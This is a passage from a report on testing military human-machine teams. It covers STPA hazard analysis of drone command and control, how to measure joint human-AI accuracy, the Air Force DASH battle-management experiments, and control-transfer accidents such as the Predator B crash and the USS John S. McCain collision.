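The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they get. A mission commander is at the top, with the fighter crew and the ground station below. Both can send either Kite a route, an attack order or an order to hold fire, and both can take control or give it up. Software on each Kite turns these orders into movements of the aircraft and its weapons, and sends back the aircraft's position, fuel and status. The analysts also write down each controller's *process model*, which is the operator's mental picture of the aircraft or the values the software has stored about it.

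The diagram has to leave out most of the engineering detail. McCafferty and Bumgardner started from a block diagram of their aircraft's components and at first could not see what controlled what. They had taken the "Datalink Management Unit" for a controller, but the design engineers told them it was an Ethernet switch. Team members also held several wrong assumptions about how the aircraft worked. Finding these assumptions was one of the most useful results of the exercise, even before anyone had identified an unsafe command.

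In the third step, analysts use four categories to identify when each command would be an *unsafe control action*, a command that leads to a hazard in a certain context. The table applies these categories to one command, the fighter crew's order to Kite 2 to hold fire, which stays in force until someone lifts it.

| Category | Unsafe control action | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The crew does not order Kite 2 to hold fire when a friendly helicopter enters its attack area and no hold is in force | Kite 2 is free to fire on the helicopter |
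| Given | The crew orders Kite 2 to hold fire when it is the only aircraft able to stop an attack on friendly troops | Kite 2 cannot protect the troops |
| Mistimed or out of order | The crew orders Kite 2 to hold fire only after it has launched a missile at the helicopter | Kite 2 was free to fire while the helicopter was in its attack area |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The crew lifts the hold when one friendly helicopter has left the area but a second is still there | Kite 2 is free to fire on the second helicopter |
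| | The crew keeps the hold after both helicopters have left and friendly troops have come under attack | Kite 2 cannot protect the troops |

Whether "hold fire" is a safe order depends on where the helicopters and troops are. A test of whether Kite 2 obeys the order would pass in every row, including those where the order is unsafe.

### From an unsafe command to a trial event

The fourth step is to write a *loss scenario* for each unsafe action, explaining how it could come about. In the first row of the table, a competent crew might fail to order a hold because it thinks one is already in force. Earlier in the sortie, the crew ordered Kite 2 to hold fire. The ground station then took control for ten minutes to steer it round a storm, and gave it back. By design, a Kite returns to the settings in its mission plan whenever control changes hands, and the plan allows it to fire. The fighter's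 display still reads HOLD because it shows the last command the crew sent. When the helicopter appears, the crew sees HOLD and does nothing, and Kite 2 attacks.

Every part met its specification. The software reset itself as required, the display showed the last command, and both crews followed the procedure. Analysts could find the flaw by asking, for every transfer of control, whether the crew's understanding of the aircraft changes when its settings change.

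Testers can turn the scenario almost directly into a trial event. The fighter crew orders a hold, and the ground station takes control of Kite 2 for an ordinary reason, then returns it. Five minutes later, a friendly helicopter flies into the attack area. All weapons are simulated, and the testers give the crew no hints. They record whether the crew renews the hold and how long it takes, then ask the crew what they thought Kite 2's setting was. Other crews fly the same event without the transfer, so the testers can tell whether it caused any failures to renew the hold.

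The programme might prefer to repair the display first, so that HOLD appears only when Kite 2 itself reports a hold. The trial event would then check the repair. Many findings need no trial with crews. McCafferty and Bumgardner sorted their remedies into design changes, training, checklist items, general procedures and functions to verify, and treated only the last group as possible test points.

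One controller's unsafe command can also lead another controller to give one. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) analyzes a scenario in which an uncrewed aircraft abandons its landing when it has too little fuel to try again. The software estimates the crosswind at the landing site from the aircraft's sideslip at altitude and abandons the landing at once if the estimate is too high. The remote operator could force a landing, but expects the aircraft to land anyway because a ground report describes the crosswind as acceptable and the aircraft's own feedback includes nothing about crosswind. When the aircraft doesn't land, the operator may simply request another landing, which the software will abandon for the same reason while the fuel runs down.

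A designer could fix this by measuring the crosswind on the ground, or by making low fuel take priority over crosswind. If the design stays the same, a tester could stage a landing with high sideslip at altitude and calm air below, then measure how long the operator takes to force the aircraft down.

### When several controllers can give the same command

The table covers only the fighter crew's orders, but Kite 2 also takes orders from the ground station. If the fighter crew does not order a hold, no harm follows as long as the ground crew orders one. The danger arises when neither crew does, and an analyst checking only one controller's commands could easily miss that case.

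*Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017), an MIT doctoral thesis, adds steps to STPA for such cases. The extension, STPA-Coordination, gives analysts four patterns of flawed coordination to look for and nine elements to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Checking communication alone would not be enough, because the fighter and ground crews could discuss Kite 2 at length without settling which of them would order a hold.

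Johnson applied the extended method to plans to fly uncrewed aircraft alongside other military and civil traffic, and found hazardous scenarios that were not in the official hazard analysis. He also used an accident-investigation version of the method on a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile battery fired on a friendly aircraft. He identified influences on the accident and recommendations that were not in the official reports, though he already knew the outcome when he did the analysis.

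Kopeikin, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), went further with STPA-Teaming, a method that searches for unsafe combinations of commands by several controllers. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, show how the combinations arise. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. More generally, with *n* controllers and *m* commands each,

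number of combinations = 2^(*n* × *m*).

The fighter crew, the ground station and Kite 2's own software, with three commands each, would already produce 512 combinations. Analysts must also consider timing. For two controllers and two commands, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings in which one controller starts or ends one command before the other controller starts or ends the second. No team could examine every combination for a large system by hand, so Kopeikin developed an algorithm that works at a more abstract level and automates part of the search.

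The search covers gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. In the Kite example, a gap would arise if each crew expected the other to order the hold. An overlap could let the fighter crew order a hold while the ground station crew ordered an attack on the same target. A transfer could go wrong if the fighter crew gave up Kite 2 before the ground station crew was ready to accept it. A mismatch might leave the ground station crew responsible for Kite 2's weapons without a working link to command them.

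To explain how an unsafe combination could occur, analysts consider nine ways in which controllers work together, such as sharing authority or joining and leaving the team mid-mission. Kopeikin applied this method to a system of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis might find something new whatever method it used. A stronger comparison would assign each method to a separate team, with equal time and no access to the other team's results.

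The need for such methods may grow. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature and found more complex forms of cooperation in systems not yet in service than in fielded ones. They caution that the sample does not represent all systems.

### Before the first flights of a neural-network aircraft

In July 2023, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, under the control of neural networks that had learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. Ryan Bowers of that squadron and John Thomas had led an STPA of the flight tests beforehand. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. The Department of Defense reports that the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

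The test plan already had several layers of protection. The aircraft would switch the network off if it exceeded limits on speed or altitude, and *command limiters* would reduce any single control input that was too large. The remote pilot could also disable the network at any time. According to Bowers and Thomas, the analysts assumed that the network could do anything at any moment, rather than trying to predict its behavior, and asked whether the protections and the people could handle whatever it did. Those people included the remote pilot, an operator for the autonomy software, a test conductor and the pilot of a crewed chase aircraft.

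Some of the problems lay entirely in the machine. The limiters checked each input separately, so they would have allowed combinations of individually acceptable inputs that were unsafe together. They also didn't account for earlier inputs, so the network could have made the aircraft swing back and forth more and more widely.

Other problems concerned the handoff between human and machine. The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on without the network being in control, and the pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing. Bowers and Thomas call the scenarios that could follow from this confusion potentially catastrophic in their paper's abstract, reproduced in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The aircraft also had a scripted manoeuvre that levelled it and steadied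 its speed so that control could return safely to the pilot, but the analysts found that the manoeuvre introduced new risks.

McCafferty and Bumgardner found almost the same display problem on their model airliner. An indicator showed that the guidance computer was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had done so. An operator could hand over control and believe the computer was flying when it had not taken over. Engineers had tested neither aircraft for this confusion, and an ordinary check of the indicator would not have revealed it, because the indicator worked as designed.

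The number of issues suggests that the earlier reviews had left many unresolved. It doesn't show how many accidents the changes prevented, since the team changed the procedures before anyone flew. The analysis also came too late for some of the best remedies. The design was already fixed, so the testers had to handle several problems through procedures. Bowers and Thomas describe these as heavy-handed and recommend doing STPA during design. The trial itself also creates hazards, which *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) gives as another reason to do STPA before testing. For example, a chase aircraft, an improvised procedure and a half-finished interface may be present only during the tests.

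### Human-autonomy teams and drone swarms

Several teams have applied these methods to arrangements like the one in the Kite example. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) covers a ground station, a crewed lead aircraft and an uncrewed wingman flown by a neural network. The analysis supplied safety constraints for separate software that intervenes to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a permitted area.

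*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) analyses a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter. The team built the analysis in a standard engineering modelling language so that engineers could trace a hazard to the part of the design that caused it. The modelling took 54 hours. The same group published a fuller treatment, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025), in *Safety Science*.

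Designers can use the analysis even earlier, to decide who should do what. Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025), in *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach*, first derive all the control responsibilities that safe flight requires, then compare ways of dividing them between the pilot and the automation. At that stage a designer can still remove a dangerous handoff by giving both halves of a task to the same controller.

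*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports observations of real operators. The researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs a five-day course to certify operators of its Valkyrie drone swarm. Trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two jobs. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched the scene, while the vehicle operator handled launch, landing and batteries. The researchers applied STPA-Coordination to two sessions held on 1 February 2024, using voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. High gusts interrupted one session, and the crews completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

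Operators sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or making a suggestion, particularly when switching jobs, which delayed tasks. Automatic alerts such as "new detection" worked, but several drones could produce so many that operators missed cues or responded late. The drones' emergency procedures also worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a task would continue after an interruption. In both sessions, the operators followed the training syllabus and the operating guidelines, so a compliance check would have found nothing wrong.

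Stensrud and colleagues proposed that the interface show more clearly who has command authority and what state each task is in, and that training include adversaries who react. They conclude that the resulting changes improved coordination, but they report no comparison of crews before and after the changes. Because the study began with breakdowns that observers had already noticed, it shows that STPA-Coordination can organise such observations and turn them into design rules, but it is weaker evidence that analysts could have predicted the breakdowns from the design alone.

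### Variation between analysts, missing probabilities and frequency

Two teams can analyse the same system and produce different lists. The Department of Defense warns that the quality of analyses varies widely with how well the analysts know the method and which experts take part. McCafferty and Bumgardner's analysis shows how much the results depend on judgement. They derived 73 unsafe control actions from 33 commands, after dropping those that could occur only if several things had already gone wrong. For example, they removed one in which the operator engaged the guidance computer without having switched it on, because this would have required wrong start-up and handover procedures, poor communication and an operator whose hands were off the controls. Their rule suited a small analysis but is risky for weapons. The Black Hawk shootdown required more lapses than that, and a team that applied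 the rule strictly might have excluded it.

One response is to involve people with the right expertise. Bowers and Thomas recommend inviting the test team, operators and system specialists, with an STPA expert if possible, and allowing at least five days for a detailed analysis. Their three sessions took eleven days, including training.

Another reply is to automate part of the work. *FASR* (2026) presents a tool that finds the unsafe control actions in a formal model of a system, and demonstrates it on an aircraft braking controller. The tool is likely to help least with the human half of the team, because nobody has a model of a tired ground crew as exact as the one engineers can write for a braking controller. A programme could at least measure the variation between analysts by having two groups study the same system separately and counting the scenarios that only one group found. Even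 if the groups found many of the same scenarios, they might still have missed some. Johnson and Kopeikin both found causes of trouble that earlier analysts had overlooked.

STPA also produces no probabilities, while the Pentagon commonly rates risks in a matrix of likelihood and severity. Defenders of STPA see the lack of probabilities as a strength. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021) argues that analysts who use such a matrix overlook hazards that nobody can quantify, until an accident reveals them. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that without probabilities, their team could no longer dismiss an action by saying that an operator would never do it, and had to ask under what circumstances an operator might.

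That is a good reason to leave numbers out of the search, but a programme that has found 73 unsafe actions and can run only twenty trial events still has to rank them. The Department of Defense accepts that teams can add a risk assessment to the results. A sensible ranking would put severe losses first, favour scenarios that need only ordinary conditions, and leave out anything an engineer could settle by inspecting the display or the code.

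The list also does not show how often crews fall into each hazard. Experienced crews might repeat the hold order after every transfer out of habit, as airline crews developed private workarounds for awkward autopilots. The entry in the analysis would be the same whether two crews out of forty missed the lapsed hold in the trial or thirty did, so the programme has to get the number from the trial and decide beforehand how many misses it will accept.

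## Setting the pass mark on joint performance

How many misses a programme can accept depends on whether it counts those of the automation, the operator or the two together. Suppose software labels vehicles in drone video as hostile or friendly, and an analyst confirms or changes each label before a strike cell acts on it. The programme could set its pass mark on the algorithm's accuracy (the share of its labels that match the truth) or on the analyst's score in an operator test, such as how quickly and correctly she reads the display. It could also set the pass mark on *joint performance*, the result that operators and automation achieve together on the mission task. Here, that is the share of labels reaching the strike cell that are correct. Either of the first two scores can improve while this share falls.

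### Why the more accurate algorithm can make the worse team

A correct label can reach the strike cell in two ways. Either the algorithm gets it right and the analyst leaves it alone, or the algorithm gets it wrong and the analyst corrects it. Therefore

team accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*r*,

where *a* is the algorithm's accuracy, *c* is the chance that the team ends up right when the algorithm is right, and *r* is the same chance when the algorithm is wrong. The earlier formula for uncaught errors covered only the algorithm's mistakes. This one also counts the harm analysts do when they overrule a correct label.

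In a hypothetical comparison, algorithm A labels 90 percent of vehicles correctly and algorithm B 94 percent. Analysts keep 98 percent of the correct labels from either algorithm. They correct 60 percent of A's mistakes, which are mostly crude, such as calling a bus a tank. They correct only 10 percent of B's mistakes, which involve vehicles that even an expert finds hard to tell apart. The table shows the results for 1,000 vehicles per team.

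| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 900 | 940 |
| Correct labels the analysts keep | 882 | 921 |
| Algorithm wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong labels the analysts correct | 60 | 6 |
| Team right | 942 (94.2%) | 927 (92.7%) |

Algorithm B is more accurate than A, but it makes a worse team with analysts because its mistakes, though fewer, are harder to catch. Analysts correct 54 fewer mistakes with B than with A and miss 14 more. They would have to correct about 35 percent of B's mistakes for the two teams to perform equally well.

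*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) shows the same effect with classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. In the teamwork it studies, the AI's accuracy matters only in cases where the user is likely to accept its answer. Developers usually train a classifier to do well across all cases, so they can end up with one that is more accurate overall but less useful to the team. The paper proposes training the classifier to improve the team's result instead.

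### Weighing a strike on a friend against a missed target

Team accuracy treats every error alike, although calling a friendly vehicle hostile could kill its crew and calling a hostile one friendly may only let it drive away. Suppose the 1,000 vehicles were half friendly and half hostile. Team A's 58 errors are 20 strikes on friends and 38 missed targets, while team B's 73 errors are 5 strikes on friends and 68 missed targets. If a strike on a friend counts as *k* missed targets, the cost of each team's errors is

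- team A: 20*k* + 38
- team B: 5*k* + 68

The two teams' weighted error totals are equal at *k* = 2. If commanders think a strike on a friend is more than twice as bad as a missed target, they should prefer team B, despite its lower accuracy. At *k* = 10, the total is 238 for team A and 118 for team B.

Many commanders would refuse to put a number on *k*. They could instead set a ceiling on strikes against friends and, from the teams that stay under it, choose the one that misses the fewest targets. They should set *k* or the ceiling before the trial, because once the results are in, someone can usually find a weighting that lets the favoured system pass.

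Which team does better also depends on the mix of vehicles. On a real road, 950 of 1,000 vehicles might be friendly. If each team kept its test error rates for friendly and hostile vehicles, team A would make about 42 errors and team B about 16, so B would do better even without weighting the errors. Testers should therefore report the share of friendly vehicles struck and the share of hostile ones missed, so that planners can apply both rates to the mix they expect. Crews may also behave differently when hostile vehicles are rare, and recalculating the totals can't correct for that.

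### Operators alone, the machine alone and the team

A joint score means little without a comparison, so a trial needs results for the operators alone, the aid alone, and the team, all on equally difficult cases. The aid helps the operators if the team does better than they do alone, and the operators contribute if the team also does better than the aid alone.

Under the formula, operators raise accuracy above the machine's own only when the wrong labels they correct outnumber the right labels they spoil, or (1 − *a*)·*r* > *a*·(1 − *c*). Analysts working with algorithm A correct 60 labels and spoil 18. With algorithm B, they correct 6 and spoil 19, so B would be more accurate without them.

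Human-AI teams often do worse than the better of the two would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

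The result varied by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Labelling a vehicle as friendly or hostile is a decision task, the kind in which teams did worse.

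Whether the human or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams gained when the human was better (*g* = 0.46) and lost when the AI was (*g* = −0.54). One experiment used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 percent, people 55 percent and the team 69 percent. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, a crew that could catch an older algorithm's mistakes may worsen the results of a newer one that outperforms the crew.

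The same researchers have since studied generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments had also tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal study of reliability.

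Neither average predicts how a particular weapon crew will perform. Results varied enormously between experiments, whose participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone. Comparing the team with whichever scored higher, the person or the machine, also sets the standard slightly too high, because chance will have raised the higher score in some experiments. But two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion, so a programme should not assume that a competent operator and a competent machine will perform better together than either would alone.

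### When the machine alone does better

When the machine alone beats the team, testers should first find out how the operators are lowering the score. The 69 percent on fake reviews could mean that people kept 90 percent of the AI's correct answers and fixed 12 percent of its wrong ones, or that they kept 80 percent and fixed 39 percent. In the first case, they mostly need help noticing errors, while in the second they overrule good advice too often. A trial has to record *c* and *r* separately to tell these cases apart.

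A lower score with the operator may not justify removing them, because the score might not measure what the operator is there to do. Suppose the analysts' 6 corrections to algorithm B all save friendly vehicles, and their 19 mistaken changes all cause missed targets. Keeping the analysts is then worthwhile if a strike on a friendly vehicle is more than about three times as bad as a missed target. The algorithm's lead also applies only to the kinds of cases in the trial, and a person may be most useful in unusual ones.

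Law or policy may also require a person to decide. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons, improvement over humans alone can be the right measure. Even then, testers should publish the machine's own score, because it shows how much accuracy is lost by using the team instead of the machine alone.

Changing the operator's job may recover some of that accuracy. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task into parts beforehand and gave each part to the human or the AI. Their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. The 2026 analysis found better results in teams with some division of labour, although those studies may have differed in other ways too.

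Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, compared ways of dividing decisions between a human and an AI in a simulated minefield. A drone scanned the roads ahead, and a human or an AI judged whether each was clear and chose a route for a ground vehicle. In some versions, the human had to approve the AI's judgement. In others, the AI could override the human, or each handled the terrain it was better at. Changing only the human's role significantly changed travel times and the number of mines hit, although the AI's technical performance stayed the same. The combined systems' results did not simply fall between the human-only and AI-only results, so testers could not have estimated them from those two baselines. The simulation used programmed rules in place of people, however, so testers would need real crews to confirm which arrangement works best.

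### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a public series of comparisons in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each sprint, software developers built planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and tried the tools in a simulated battle.

In the first DASH sprint, held in April, US and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions against something in the battlespace were possible, permissible and desirable. They worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and a military coding team. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions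 as humans alone, with errors "on par with human error". Because the unaided run came first, practice may explain some of the gain.

The second experiment, in July, involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the seven teams' tools each needed under ten seconds to make a recommendation. They produced about 30 times as many options as people working without them, with similar accuracy. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised that above 90 percent.

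Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An operator who looked at all of one company's solutions would have had about half a second for each. The software ranked its suggestions, so the number of options matters less than whether operators choose a valid one from near the top of the list, which counting options doesn't measure.

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that some of the plans would not have worked. He described the errors as subtle, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor in certain weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Subtle errors are likely to give a low *r*, as with algorithm B.

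In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British operators planned courses of action for problems such as moving aircraft to a new base. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that humans typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 percent.

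Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the operators under stress, gave them problems outside their normal training, and replaced their usual data with unclassified stand-ins. The company with the best tool had carefully reformatted the briefing material so its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

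The published results give speed, the number of options and the validity of the software's output, but not the joint score, which is the share of valid decisions among those operators reached with the tools. That score could be lower than the best tool's. If operators spoiled one in twenty of its valid plans, the team could reach only about 95 percent, even if they caught every invalid one. The team's decisions could also be better than the tool's in ways that a validity check would miss. One participant described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation to build on.

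The DASH organisers were exploring what software to buy, so they had good reason to let developers change it during the experiments. In the second experiment, developers often sat beside the battle managers and improved their tools from the feedback (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*). An acceptance trial would have to freeze the software, vary the order of aided and unaided runs, and score the decisions the operators made.

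Later experiments moved some way towards this. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an Air Force researcher describes software that assessed in real time both baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools. The article gives no accuracy figures.

### Cost, changing software and the vendor's responsibility

Joint trials are expensive. A crew can handle far fewer images in a shift than the million recorded images an algorithm can process overnight, and each run needs instructors, simulators and operators whom their units also need. But finding a problem late can cost more. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, calls early tests of human-machine teaming critical to avoiding costly rework. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by a US think tank, recommends that operators work with developers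 early and that both agree on measures with testers, because technical scores may not track operational performance. The DASH experiments suggest that a useful early comparison can take as little as two weeks.

A joint score also applies only to the crews and software version tested. Suppose half the crews using algorithm A correct 90 percent of its mistakes and the other half correct 30 percent. The average is still 60 percent, but the better crews reach 97.2 percent accuracy and the weaker ones only 91.2. Together they would meet a pass mark of 94 percent average accuracy even though the weaker crews fall below it, so the programme should also set a minimum share of crews that must pass individually.

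Software updates are harder to handle because they can arrive faster than testers can organise trials. If the programme replaced algorithm A with B, an automated test would show an improvement from 90 to 94 percent while the team got worse. Repeating the whole trial after every update would be impractical, but testers could compare the new version's mistakes with the old one's. If the kinds of mistake have changed, they need to measure *r* again with at least a few crews.

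A vendor can control its algorithm but not the crew's training, fatigue or staffing, so it may reasonably object to losing a contract because analysts missed errors that its specification allowed. Responsibility is even less clear when several companies' tools work together. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes a May 2026 experiment, following DASH, in which tools from different companies identified possible targets or other entities, matched weapons and other capabilities to them and generated courses of action. A bad plan could come from any of the tools, the links between them or the operators.

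The programme can hold each vendor to a component requirement and take responsibility for the joint result itself. Testers would need to record each tool's inputs and outputs, and what the operators did with those outputs, so that they could trace a failure to its source. Vendors would still be accountable for problems within their control, such as a display that makes wrong labels hard to notice.

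Component tests therefore remain necessary as a first gate. They are cheap to repeat, can cover far more cases than a crew could, and keep obviously poor software from wasting operators' time. The joint pass mark can also help set the component requirement. For a required team accuracy *T*, and provided that *c* is greater than *r*, rearranging the formula gives

*a* ≥ (*T* − *r*) / (*c* − *r*).

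Suppose the team must reach 94 percent accuracy and analysts keep 98 percent of the algorithm's correct labels. If they also correct 60 percent of its mistakes, the algorithm needs to be about 89.5 percent accurate. If they correct only 10 percent, it needs to be about 95.5 percent accurate. Algorithm A would meet its pass mark and algorithm B would not, but the programme can't know where to set either mark until it has measured how often real analysts correct each algorithm's mistakes.

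## Testing transfers of control between crews and autonomous systems

A joint score is easiest to interpret when everyone keeps the same job throughout the trial, but in many military systems control moves during the mission. A ground station passes a drone to a fighter crew, software returns an aircraft to its operator, or a sailor transfers throttle control to a colleague at the next console. The team can fail during a transfer even if either side would have done well with full control.

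A transfer can leave nobody in control if the giver lets go before the receiver takes over. Two parties can also have control at once and send conflicting commands, or one party can have control without knowing it. The right party may also receive control but lack information needed to use it, such as the position of a switch.

The most likely failure depends on who is giving control to whom. When one crew relieves another at the same consoles, the settings stay the same, but the new crew may not learn everything the old crew knew. The operators on USS Gettysburg who were unaware of the identification fault had just come on watch, according to The Washington Times (2025). An operator who moves between stations keeps her knowledge of the mission, but the new station's switches may be in different positions. A machine may return control unexpectedly to an operator who has only been monitoring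 and needs time to catch up. An operator may also think a machine has taken over when it has not, as could have happened with the display on McCafferty and Bumgardner's model airliner.

### The Predator crash near Nogales, 2006

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The drone was flying for US Customs and Border Protection, with a pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how transferring control between two consoles stopped the engine.

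The pilot flew the aircraft from one of two nearly identical consoles while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a lever with three positions. On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position opened the fuel valve and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the same lever adjusted the iris, and operators usually left it in the middle.

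When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera console without consulting the checklist, which included a step to match the two consoles' levers first. The camera console's lever was in the middle, so the transfer shut off the fuel.

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. The main display on his new console showed no engine data, because camera operators did not use it. A second display mixed engine warnings with others without sorting them by urgency, and the console used the same tone for every fault. On battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and the transponder that air traffic controllers used to track it.

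The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen too, so he sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, a path it flies by itself when it loses contact with the ground. With its engine stopped, the aircraft sank too low for radio contact. The second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

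The frozen console was a component failure, and earlier freezes had gone unresolved. But the lever, the fuel valve and the lost-link software all worked as designed. The pilot did not realise that transferring control had turned a camera setting into a command to cut the fuel.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence was a condition of his approval to fly. It also found that giving one lever two functions could cause an engine shutdown. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft operated by the Coast Guard had stopped after a switch between consoles, but that crew restarted it. The earlier incident makes it hard to blame the crash on one careless pilot, but nobody can calculate the risk per transfer without knowing how many transfers went well. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*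 (Carrigan, Long and colleagues) also found many underlying errors that the NTSB's report had not addressed.

### The USS John S. McCain collision, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

A few minutes earlier, the captain had noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering while a sailor at the next station, the lee helm, took over the throttles. Somebody also transferred the steering. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis, it remains unclear who did it, because both sailors involved in the transfer said they had been moving only the throttles.

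The crew of the USS John S McCain could steer the ship from five stations. The steering system was in backup manual mode, which let any station take the steering without the consent of the station that had it, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018) by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

The helmsman of the USS John S McCain had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against a current. When steering moved to the lee helm station, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. His wheel no longer had any effect, so he reported a loss of steering. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) found that no supervisor knew about the transfer and that nobody on the bridge questioned his report.

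The transfer had also unlinked the throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept its speed for another 68 seconds, and the difference turned the ship further left. Sailors at the emergency steering station in the stern then took control while the rudder setting there was 33 degrees left. The Navy blamed the sailor at that station for not checking the setting first, while the Singapore investigators attributed the setting to a steering test.

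The Diplomat (2017) counted five unnecessary transfers of steering between stations in two minutes. Each time, the rudder moved to the angle set at the new station. Recorded data show that the lee helm had control of the steering about 20 seconds before 5:21. The ships collided just before 5:24, so the crew had a little over three minutes to find out who was steering.

The ship's steering and propulsion never failed mechanically, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The consoles, rudder and engines responded to the commands they received, but the crew did not know which station controlled the steering, and the lee helmsman did not know that the throttles were unlinked.

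The NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and inadequate procedures, and listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. According to the findings reproduced by PassageMaker, a boating magazine, the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control, and the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. Several sailors had come from a cruiser with a very different console. Better training might have prevented the collision, and so might a console that displayed "steering: lee helm" in large letters in front of the helmsman.

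### The drone-boat accidents off California, 2025

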